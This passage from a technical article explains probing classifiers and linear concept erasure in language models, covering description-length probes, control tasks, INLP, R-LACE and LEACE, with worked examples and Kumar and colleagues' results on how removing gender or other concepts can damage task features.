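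The online code pays this cost indirectly. Alice divides the labels into S blocks and sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, starting from the same random seed. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until Bob has all the labels:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

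The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

For example, 1,000 labels with two equally likely values take 1,000 bits without compression. Suppose Alice sends them in blocks of 100, 100 and 800, and compares the cost for a real concept with the cost for random labels:

| Block | Real concept | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 100 bits | 100 bits |
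| Next 100 | 50 bits | 90 bits |
| Last 800 | 160 bits | 320 bits |
| Total | 310 bits | 510 bits |

After 100 examples, the probe for the real concept needs 0.5 bits per label, while the probe for the random labels needs 0.9 and has learned almost nothing. After 200 examples, they need 0.2 and 0.4 bits. If Alice then trained both on all 1,000 labels, they might reach the same accuracy, but the total number of bits would still be higher for the random labels because they took more data to learn. This total depends on the learning curve, which Pimentel and Cotterell later analysed with their Bayesian measure.

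Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average of Σ log₂ p_θ(label | activation)

Here α is a distribution over possible weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and the average is over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the length of the code for the probe's weights, and the second is the length of the code for the labels. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions needs only a short code, because Bob doesn't need its exact value.

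They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with the probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the least selective. Layer 0 is ELMo's fixed word vectors. Code lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, random (%) | Code length, real | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
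| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. This makes sense because a word's identity determines its random tag, whereas its real part of speech can depend on context. Yet the random labels took about 1.7 times as many bits to encode, because the probe had to learn an unrelated fact about each word. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of probe on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random labels for eight of them, but the real labels had a shorter code length for all ten.

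The variational code also produced smaller probes for real labels than for random ones, because its training method removes units that add more to the code length than they save. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers kept 33 and 49 units for real parts of speech, compared with 214 and 137 for random labels. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Which of ELMo's two contextual layers had the higher accuracy depended on the probe's random seed, while code length was consistently shorter for the first.

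Description length also separated trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random matrices. On another collection of sentences, probes on the first contextual layer predicted part of speech with 97.8% accuracy for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one. The online code took 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one, compared with 462,000 for the word vectors alone. Mixing in context at random therefore saved more than half as many bits as the trained layer did.

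The two codes sometimes give different sizes for such effects. For labelling phrases by grammatical type, random mixing saved about 12% as much as the trained first layer when measured with the online code, but 53% as much with the variational code. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the random network's second layer had a slightly shorter variational code than the trained network's, but a longer online code. Code lengths are more informative than accuracies for comparing networks, but small differences need checking with both codes.

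### Concepts the network does not need

Comparisons with random labels and untrained networks test whether a probe's success reflects something the network learned, but not whether the network learned it because its main task required it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy addressed the second question by training networks on tasks for which a concept was useless.

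Their main task was natural language inference, in which a network classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, which left 69,652 pairs for training. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed both sets for tense, using separate sentences in the past and present. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject, using only singular subjects, and for that of the object.

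The probes scored almost the same whether or not the network needed the concept for its task. For an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe for tense was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% accurate when tense was useless. The corresponding figures were 79.5% and 78.8% for subject number, and 76.1% and 75.5% for object number, with chance at 50%. Across four kinds of network and three concepts, removing the need for the concept never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising the relevant words, because the words that carried the concept in the test sentences never carried it in the training sentences.

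Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced them with random vectors in the averaging LSTM and trained it on the full inference task, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But some information remained that neither the main task nor the pretrained vectors could explain. With random vectors, accuracy was 63.8% after training on the ordinary sample and 63.1% after training on the past-tense pairs.

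Automatic rules selected the sentences for this experiment. They agreed with the benchmark's tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings. Each string consisted of the letters *a* and *b*, and the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could predict its presence with accuracy well above chance.

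Smaller networks retained less information about the concept *c*, although they did the main task equally well. Enlarging the probe did not consistently raise its accuracy. These results suggest that a network with spare capacity may carry irrelevant features of its input forward because nothing in training removes them. A probe can therefore reach high accuracy on a real concept that the main task did not need, even when the probe is selective and the network is trained.

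### Controls on newer language models

These experiments used small, older networks, and Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers such as BERT. The exact figures may not hold for newer, larger networks, but researchers still use the controls, as Wang and colleagues did in their study of the Pythia models. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues present control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's method to the part-of-speech dataset MasakhaPOS, giving every distinct word a random tag.

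A control task does not test whether a probe identifies the particular neurons that carry a concept. A sparse probe gives most neurons a weight of exactly zero, and researchers have treated the few with nonzero weights as the location of a behaviour. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested such a claim about neurons that predict when a language model will give a false answer.

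In one experiment, researchers asked the model Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it always or never answered correctly. They then trained a sparse probe on the model's 348,160 neurons. For general trivia, the probe selected nine neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.81 on new questions. For biomedical questions, it selected eight and reached 0.97. For questions from web searches, it selected four and reached only 0.63.

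To see whether the selection was stable, they refitted the probe five times for each set of questions, on random resamples of the training data. They compared the selected neurons by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either. The average similarity was 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedicine and 0.45 for web searches. At 0.47, two selections of ten neurons would share about six.

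The likely reason is that many neurons carry nearly the same signal. A sparse probe is trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of its weights' absolute values. If two neurons always have the same activation, a weight of 2 on one has the same effect and penalty as a weight of 1 on each, so small quirks in the data can determine which neuron the probe keeps. A penalty on squared weights would be 4 for the single neuron and 2 for the pair, so it favours splitting the weight. When Cavus and colleagues refitted with squared weights, at most a quarter of the sparse probe's neurons remained among the top-ranked ones, and for web searches none did. Of the 22 neurons they examined across the three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, in absolute value, with at least one neuron the probe had not selected.

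These results count against the claim about location. They don't count against the claim that the information is decodable, because the probes still detected false answers. Cavus and colleagues tested only two closely related models, and they acknowledge that their thresholds for stability are rules of thumb.

A high probe score can also hide changes in how a model organises information. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had Ministral 3 8B evaluate nested true-or-false expressions one step at a time. They trained linear probes to predict each step's result from the model's activations. They also computed manifold capacity, which measures, without training a classifier, how easily a flat boundary separates the activations for "true" from those for "false".

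Capacity for a step's result peaked just before the model wrote it, fell almost to the level expected by chance, and rose again when a later step needed the result. The probes' accuracy stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two steps. Chun and colleagues interpret the probe's score as showing that the model retained the result, and capacity as showing when the result was ready for use. The second rise occurred even when they told the model to leave earlier results out of its working, so the model was not merely preparing to write them down. But capacity, like a probe's score, is measured from the activations, so its timing can only suggest when the model uses them.

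## The mathematics of removing a concept linearly

The simplest way to defeat a linear probe is to subtract from each activation x its component along the probe's direction. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the edit is

Px = x − (w · x)w, or P = I − wwᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. P is an orthogonal projection that removes the component along w and preserves everything perpendicular to w. The edit is guaranteed to stop only that probe from predicting the concept, and a new linear probe trained on the edited activations can often still predict it. Researchers have therefore looked for edits that stop all linear probes at once.

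### Removing one probe's direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeated the edit until new probes failed. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and repeat.

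In theory, the loop stops when no linear probe does better than always predicting the most common label. In practice, the researcher sets the number of rounds. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

The product of INLP's projections is itself a projection, which is not true of products of projections in general. Each probe's weights start at zero, and training changes them only by adding multiples of the activations, which no longer have any component along the earlier directions. Each new direction is therefore perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and after n rounds the combined edit is P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ.

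Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, using the 7,500 words most associated with men and the 7,500 most associated with women. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP, but a small nonlinear network could still separate them.

INLP can remove far more than it needs to. Suppose each activation has two features, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance between them is 0.5. The concept has two equally common values, coded as +1 and −1. Its covariance is 0.5 with x₁ and 0 with x₂.

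A linear probe fitted by least squares has weights of 2/3 on x₁ and −1/3 on x₂. It uses x₂, which has no covariance with the concept, because subtracting some of x₂ cancels variation in x₁ that is irrelevant to the concept. Projecting out the direction (2, −1) turns each activation into

(0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂)

The edited features have covariances of 0.1 and 0.2 with the concept. A new probe can still explain about 3.6% of the label's variance, compared with 33% before the edit. A second round removes this remainder along with the only dimension left, so every activation becomes (0, 0). Setting x₁ to 0 would have erased the concept linearly and kept x₂.

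### Searching for the best projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searched directly for a projection that makes the best linear probe as bad as possible. They fixed the number of dimensions to remove, k, and framed the search as a minimax game:

min over θ, max over P in 𝒫ₖ, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

Here 𝒫ₖ is the set of orthogonal projections that remove k dimensions, yₙ is the label of activation xₙ, and ℓ is the loss. The probe's weights θ are chosen to lower the loss, and the projection P is chosen to raise it. The researchers recommend the smallest k that raises the loss as far as possible.

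For a single numerical label and squared error, the game has an exact solution, which is to remove the direction given by the covariances between the activation's features and the label. In the two-feature example, that direction is (1, 0), so the projection sets x₁ to 0. INLP instead removes the direction of the best probe's weights, which generally differs from the covariance direction when the features are correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues used this difference to prove that INLP doesn't always find the smallest set of directions.

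They found no such formula for classification. One difficulty is that the set of projections isn't convex, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. So they enlarged the set to include all such averages. The enlarged set, called the Fantope, contains the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add to a fixed total. Their algorithm, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), alternates between adjusting θ to lower the loss and adjusting P to raise it, and returns P to the Fantope after each adjustment.

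To compare R-LACE with INLP, they removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then trained a linear classifier to predict each person's profession:

| Edit | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8 | 77.3 |

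Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. R-LACE reduced the probe's accuracy to that level by removing one direction, while INLP had to remove about 100 and lowered accuracy on professions by seven points. The INLP paper had concluded from its experiments that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender. The R-LACE results suggest instead that many directions can help a probe predict gender, but removing the right one is enough to stop every linear probe from predicting it.

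An experiment with R-LACE also shows that an erased concept can still look present. The researchers removed a single direction from the raw pixels of small face photographs, and the accuracy of a linear classifier for glasses fell to within one percentage point of always giving the more common answer. The edit worked by adding something like sunglasses to every face.

Other methods find the directions to remove without using a game. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which removes the direction between the two classes' mean activations. The paper found that one projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) proposed spectral attribute removal, which uses singular value decomposition, a matrix factorisation,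 to find and remove the directions in which the activations covary most with the labels.

### Linear guardedness

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when an edit defeats every linear probe and derived the smallest edit that does so. They use X for the activation and Z for its label. A linear predictor computes one score for each class as b + AX, where b is a list of constants and A is a matrix of weights.

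The activations linearly guard the labels if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction under any non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy or squared error.

This definition covers infinitely many predictors and losses, but Belrose and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to each of these simpler conditions:

- Every class has the same mean activation.
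- Every feature of the activation has zero covariance with every label.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output for every class.

The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Let μ_c be the mean activation of class c. For any linear predictor,

E[ℓ(b + AX, c) | Z = c] ≥ ℓ(b + Aμ_c, c)

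The left-hand side is the predictor's average loss on class c, and the right-hand side is its loss at the class's mean activation. If all the class means equal the overall mean μ, the right-hand side becomes ℓ(b + Aμ, c), the loss from always predicting b + Aμ. Averaging over the classes then shows that the linear predictor does no better than this constant prediction, and so no better than the best constant prediction.

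The converse is easiest to see for logistic regression with labels 0 and 1. The best constant prediction is p, the share of cases labelled 1. At this point the probe's weights are all zero, and the derivative of the average loss with respect to them is

E[(p − Z)X] = −Cov(X, Z)

If no linear probe can beat the best constant prediction, every covariance between the activations and the labels must be zero, because otherwise a small change in the probe's weights would lower the loss. It is enough for this condition to hold under cross-entropy loss. So if activations have zero linear usable information, the measure that Xu and colleagues defined, no linear probe can beat the best constant prediction under any other convex loss either.

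The link between means and covariances is a short calculation. Let Z_c be 1 for members of class c and 0 for everyone else, and let P(c) be the share of cases in that class. Then

Cov(X, Z_c) = P(c)(μ_c − μ)

Every class has some members, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

### What an edit must remove

Consider any edit that multiplies an activation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b. Let G be the matrix of covariances between the features and the labels, with one column for each class. Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so

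Cov(PX + b, Z) = PG

The edited activations linearly guard the labels if and only if PG = 0, which means that P sends every column of G to zero.

This condition explains why removing one direction was enough for gender. With two classes, the columns of G all lie along the line between the two class means, so an edit has to remove only that direction. Mean projection does this, and Belrose and colleagues showed that spectral attribute removal is equivalent to mean projection when the concept is a single number with two values. With more classes, spectral attribute removal guards the labels if it removes every direction that covaries with them.

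For k classes, G has at most k − 1 linearly independent columns, because the labels Z_c always add up to 1, so their covariances with any feature add up to 0. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's activations, the method removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, describe SPLINCE, a 2025 method that also requires P to leave the covariance between the activations and the main task unchanged. PG = 0 alone does not protect features correlated with the concept in this way.

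### The LEACE formula

Many edits satisfy PG = 0, including one that replaces every activation with zeros. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) chooses the edit with the smallest mean squared change, E‖PX + b − X‖². The solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. W is the whitening matrix, which equals Σ^(−1/2) if the activations vary in every direction. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WG. W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which reverses the whitening.

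The edit has three steps:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean and multiply by W, so that the features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1.
2. **Project.** Remove the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the labels.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺ and add the mean back.

In the two-feature example, the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, with variances of 3 and 1. Whitening can therefore use

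s = (x₁ + x₂)/√3 and d = x₁ − x₂

These features differ from those W produces only by a change of axes, which doesn't affect the result. Their covariances with the concept are 0.5/√3 and 0.5, so the direction to remove, scaled to length 1, is (1/2, √3/2). The component along it is (2x₁ − x₂)/√3. Subtracting that component leaves s = (√3/2)x₂ and d = −0.5x₂. After unwhitening, the sum of the original features is 1.5x₂ and their difference is −0.5x₂. Solving for the two features shows that LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₂, x₂).

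The table compares this edit with the others. The last column gives the covariances of the two edited features with the concept.

| Edit | Result | Mean squared change | Covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂) | 0.6 | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 and 0 |
| Mean projection | (0, x₂) | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| LEACE | (0.5x₂, x₂) | 0.75 | 0 and 0 |

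Mean projection and LEACE both erase the concept linearly, but LEACE changes the activations less. One can check directly that no linear edit does better. Any such edit replaces x₁ with some combination ax₁ + cx₂, whose covariance with the concept is 0.5a, so a must be 0. The mean squared change in x₁ is then

E[(cx₂ − x₁)²] = c² − c + 1

This is smallest at c = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. The other feature, x₂, has no covariance with the concept, so it can stay as it is.

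For a concept with two values, there is a simpler form of the LEACE formula. If g is the vector of covariances between the features and the concept, and Σ has an inverse, then

r(x) = x − g · [gᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [gᵀΣ⁻¹g]

The best least-squares probe has weights Σ⁻¹g, where g is the direction between the class means. LEACE uses this probe to determine how much to subtract, but subtracts along g. INLP uses the probe's direction for both steps, and mean projection uses g for both.

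### Why the best projection is oblique

The INLP and R-LACE papers both used orthogonal projections, partly because an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. But the condition PG = 0 determines only which directions P must send to zero, not which subspace the edited activations end up in, and a different subspace may be closer to the data.

In the example, mean projection sets x₁ to 0 for every activation. LEACE instead sets x₁ to 0.5x₂, the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂. This keeps the part of x₁ that can be predicted from x₂, without revealing the concept. It also moves the activations less on average, because x₁ and x₂ tend to rise and fall together. Both edits move points parallel to the x₁ axis, but LEACE's projection is oblique because this direction isn't perpendicular to the line x₁ = 0.5x₂, where the points end up.

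Belrose and colleagues give a simpler case. Let x₁ and the concept z be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. The best orthogonal projection that guards z replaces x₂ with 0, which produces a mean squared change of 2, while the oblique projection replaces x₂ with x₁, which produces a mean squared change of 1.

Whitening removes the correlations between features, so the remaining features can't help estimate the removed part. An orthogonal projection is therefore the best choice after whitening, but it usually becomes oblique when the researcher reverses the whitening. The same edit is also the smallest under any squared distance that weights the features differently or combines them, because each edited feature can be chosen by solving a separate least-squares problem.

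Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can lengthen an activation. For instance, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (0.5, 1). When the researchers applied LEACE at every layer of some language models, the activations grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by using a weighted average of LEACE and an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The average still hides the labels from linear classifiers because both projections send G to zero.

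A smaller change is possible if each activation's label is known when the edit is applied. Oracle LEACE uses these labels to shift each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. In the two-feature example, it replaces x₁ with x₁ − 0.5z, for a mean squared change of 0.25. Ordinary LEACE needs labels to compute its formula but not to apply it to new activations.

On the BERT biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on gender and was about 100 times faster than R-LACE. Accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations.

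### Exactly what the guarantee covers

LEACE's guarantee depends on class means and needs no trained probe. INLP stops when a particular classifier fails, which could be due to poor training or too little data. With LEACE, a researcher can calculate the means and covariances in one pass through the data, then check the result by comparing the class means after the edit. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, by Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), uses LEACE as a first step for this reason. Its main method is designed to make the classes' whole distributions alike, but its training objective doesn't explicitly force their means to be equal.

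LEACE protects only against linear predictors. It makes the class means equal, but the classes can still differ in variance or in other ways that a nonlinear probe can detect. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

The guarantee also covers only convex losses, not accuracy. A linear probe on guarded activations can therefore be more accurate than always guessing the most common label, as in the earlier example with four activations. For concepts measured on a continuous scale, such as age, the LEACE guarantee covers only squared error.

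Finally, the guarantee is exact only for the sample whose means and covariances the researcher used to compute the edit. It is approximate for new activations from the same source, because the means of two samples differ slightly, and there is no guarantee for data from another source. Even in the original sample, the guarantee covers the data as a whole, not each group within it. Ravfogel and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers might be unable to recover gender across a whole set of biographies but still recover it among the nurses. When they used INLP to make classifiers fairer, they therefore trained the probe in each round only on people from one randomly chosen profession.

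## Proofs and tests where the concept is correlated with the task

In collections of biographies, some professions are strongly associated with gender. Features that help a classifier predict profession therefore also help a probe predict gender, and removing whatever predicts gender can damage the profession features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the probe doesn't need the profession features. They also tested two removal methods on classifiers that did not use the concept being removed. Both methods could harm these classifiers and sometimes made them start using the concept.

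### Why a probe uses features it does not need

If a concept's own features predict its labels imperfectly, one would expect a probe to use any correlated feature that raises its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues wanted to know what happens when there is no accuracy to gain, so they made assumptions that favour the probe:

- The network is frozen, and each activation has two separate parts. The concept features change when the concept changes in the input, and the task features do not.
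- A linear probe that reads only the concept features can classify every training example correctly. Call this the clean probe.
- Among the examples nearest to the clean probe's boundary, the task features also separate the two concept classes.
- Training finds the probe with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example.

The last assumption has some justification, because when a linear boundary can separate the classes, logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin probe if training continues indefinitely.

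Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers, a task feature followed by a concept feature. One concept class contains the activations (1, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and the other contains their negatives. The sign of the first number gives the task label and the sign of the second gives the concept label, so the two labels agree in four of the six cases.

The clean probe has weights (0, 1). Its nearest examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at a distance of 1, so its margin is 1. A probe with weights (0.5, 0.5) also classifies every case correctly, but with a larger margin. It gives the first class scores of 1, 2 and 1, and dividing the lowest score by the length of the weight vector, 0.71, gives a margin of 1.41. No probe has a larger margin, because (0.5, 0.5) is the shortest weight vector that gives (1, 1) a score of at least 1. Maximum-margin training therefore puts as much weight on the task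 as on the concept, although the concept feature alone was enough to classify every case.

The general proof rotates the clean probe slightly towards the task features. Let w be the clean probe's weights, scaled so that the nearest examples score 1 or −1, let c and t be an example's concept and task features, and let e be a direction among the task features. After a rotation by an angle φ, the score is

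cos φ (w · c) + ‖w‖ sin φ (e · t)

The rotation does not change the length of the weight vector, so a higher score means a greater distance from the boundary. For a nearest example in the positive class, the first term falls from 1 by only about φ²/2. The second term grows in proportion to φ, and under the third assumption e can be chosen so that this term is positive for all the nearest examples in that class and negative for those in the other. A small enough rotation therefore moves all the nearest examples further from the boundary. The remaining examples started beyond the old margin and stay beyond it, so the clean probe did not have the largest margin.

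Kumar and colleagues add in their appendix that the third assumption is also necessary if there is only one concept feature. For example, adding (−1, 1) to the first class and (1, −1) to the second means the weights must give both (1, 1) and (−1, 1) a score of at least 1. The shortest vector that does so is (0, 1), the clean probe.

### What projecting out the probe does to the task

If the weights of INLP's first probe, scaled to length 1, are w_t for the task features and w_c for the concept features, projecting out that probe changes the task features to

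t′ = t − (w_t · t + w_c · c) w_t

Unless one set of weights is zero, the new task features depend partly on the concept. In the example, the projection sends (t, c) to ((t − c)/2, (c − t)/2). It changes the task value of (1, 3) from 1 to −1 and that of (1, −3) from 1 to 2, so two cases with the same task label now have task values with opposite signs.

A task classifier that used only the sign of the task feature was right in all six cases before the edit. After the edit, it is right in two, wrong in two, and has the other two on its boundary. Its answers also now depend on the concept, because no case in the first concept class still has a positive task value and no case in the second still has a negative one.

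Kumar and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, INLP always mixes the features in this way if the probe gives weight to both concept and task features. Later rounds cannot undo the mixing, because a projection discards information. If the probe gave no weight to the concept features, the first round would damage the task features and leave the concept untouched, but they call this case very unlikely in the appendix. They also proved that activations shrink with each round as long as each new probe finds a new direction in which they vary, so enough rounds can reduce them to zero, as two rounds do in the example. This result is less surprising, since every round removes a dimension, and it doesn't establish how many rounds a real network can withstand.

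### Training a network against a probe

Adversarial removal changes the network instead of editing its activations afterwards. A probe learns to predict the concept from a layer while the layer learns to support the main task and defeat the probe. Its objective is roughly

loss on the main task − loss of the probe

The hope is that when the probe can do no better than expected, the layer has dropped the concept.

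The earlier lemma also applies to classifiers for the main task, which may use concept features to widen their margin even when the task features suffice. Swapping the coordinates of the six activations gives an example. One task class now contains (1, 1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number is still the task feature t and the second is the concept feature c. The other class contains their negatives. If the layer can pass on only one number, passing on t gives the main task a margin of 1. Passing on (t + c)/√2, which also uses the concept, is better for the main task because it raises the margin to 1.41. From either number, a probe with a single threshold can predict the concept correctly in at most four of the six cases, so its accuracy can't be used to tell whether the layer uses the concept.

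Kumar and colleagues proved that such a layer exists under their assumptions for a linear layer on top of a frozen network. Their proof that it also has a lower combined loss is narrower than their result for accuracy because it requires further assumptions. On the examples nearest to a clean task classifier's boundary, the task and concept labels must agree, and the concept features must help the main task more than they help the probe.

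### Tests on classifiers that did not use the concept

Kumar and colleagues then tested both methods without imposing these assumptions. They used three real datasets and one that they constructed:

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as *never* |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
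| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet's sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

They fine-tuned RoBERTa for the real datasets and represented each sentence in the synthetic one by the sum of its GloVe word vectors. They varied how often the two labels agreed in the data given to the removal method, from 50% (no correlation) to 99%.

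To test INLP, they first trained a clean task classifier on examples that all had the same concept label, much as Ravichander and colleagues had trained networks only on past-tense sentences. Because the label never varied, the concept could not help the classifier predict the task. They then froze the classifier and applied 20 rounds of INLP to its activations. A method that removed only the concept would have left the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

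On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of label agreement above 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60% at the same levels. On the synthetic text, it fell to 50% at every level, including the one with no correlation, and it fell sooner when the labels agreed more often. Amnesic probing counts a drop in performance after removal as evidence that a model used the concept, so it would have wrongly indicated that these classifiers did.

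Stopping INLP when accuracy on the main task starts to fall did not solve the problem. Using synthetic text, the researchers changed a sentence's length and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability moved. At 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, changing the length moved the probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. The first rounds had made a clean classifier depend on length, as the mixing theorem predicts.

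Researchers usually can't rewrite a tweet as if someone of another gender had written it. For real data, Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a spuriousness score, based on the minority group of examples where the usual pairing of task and concept labels breaks down:

spuriousness = |1 − (classifier's minority accuracy / clean classifier's minority accuracy)|

For example, if a clean classifier gets 80% of the minority group right and the tested classifier gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the direct measurement. But it can't distinguish a classifier that uses the concept from one that is simply inaccurate. A classifier that guesses, with 50% accuracy, would score 0.375 in this example without using the concept. The score is most informative when overall accuracy has not fallen.

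The researchers tried several strengths of adversarial removal and kept the one that removed the concept best. On MultiNLI, the resulting classifiers had lower spuriousness scores than ordinary ones, but still well above zero. On the Twitter datasets, the scores barely improved. On the synthetic text, adversarial training gave a higher score than ordinary training, which gave zero. Adding the adversary to a clean MultiNLI classifier raised its score at every level of agreement.

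The probe's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped falling at about the rate at which the concept and main-task labels agree. If they agree 80% of the time, a probe can predict the concept with about 80% accuracy from any layer that supports the main task. Accuracy at that level is therefore consistent with successful removal but doesn't prove it, because a layer that still carries concept features can give the same result.

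### How far the assumptions carry

The result assumes that activations are divided into task features and concept features, though real activations aren't. This assumption makes the result stronger, because a probe that fails when the features are separate is unlikely to do better when they are mixed. Assuming that the concept features are enough to predict the concept also makes the result stronger. If they weren't, the task features would raise the probe's accuracy, so it would be even more likely to use them.

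The assumption about the nearest examples is easier to violate. As with the pair (−1, 1) and (1, −1), a single exception in each class can make the clean probe optimal, and a large dataset may well contain such exceptions. Real probes are also usually trained for a limited time and with a penalty on large weights, so they don't reach the maximum margin exactly. The lemma therefore describes something that can happen under favourable conditions, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

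It also doesn't establish how much weight the probe gives the task features, and even a small weight can be harmful. If the concept values in the six-point example were ten times as large, the maximum-margin probe would lie only about 6 degrees from the concept axis, instead of 45. Projecting it out would still change the task value of (1, 30) from 1 to about −2. The damage depends on the task weight multiplied by the probe's score, and the score grows with the concept feature.

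Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP and R-LACE papers, accepts that one can construct cases where INLP finds the wrong directions, but maintains that the methods are effective in practice. The results on the BERT biographies give this reply some support. Although some professions are associated with gender, removing 100 directions with INLP lowered accuracy on professions by about seven points, a real loss but much smaller than the one on MultiNLI. One difference is that the MultiNLI classifier was frozen and could not adapt to the edited activations.

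In an experiment where removal should have changed nothing, INLP reduced the classifier to guessing on one real dataset and nearly to guessing on two others. This is good evidence against trusting INLP by default when labels are correlated, even though the theorems don't prove that it must fail. Kumar and colleagues recommend routine use of their own test, which requires a removal method to leave a clean classifier clean. They conjecture that any probe-based method will fail in similar ways, but they studied only two.

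### What LEACE leaves behind in each task group

LEACE, published a year later, removes the line between the class means instead of the probe's direction. In the six-point example, the class means are (1/3, 7/3) and its negative, so this line is much closer to the concept axis than the maximum-margin probe was. The table shows how each edit changes the task feature:

| Activation (task, concept) | Concept class | Task value after one round of INLP | Task value after LEACE |
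|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | First | 0 | 0.79 |
| (1, 3) | First | −1 | 0.53 |
| (−1, 3) | First | −2 | −1.32 |
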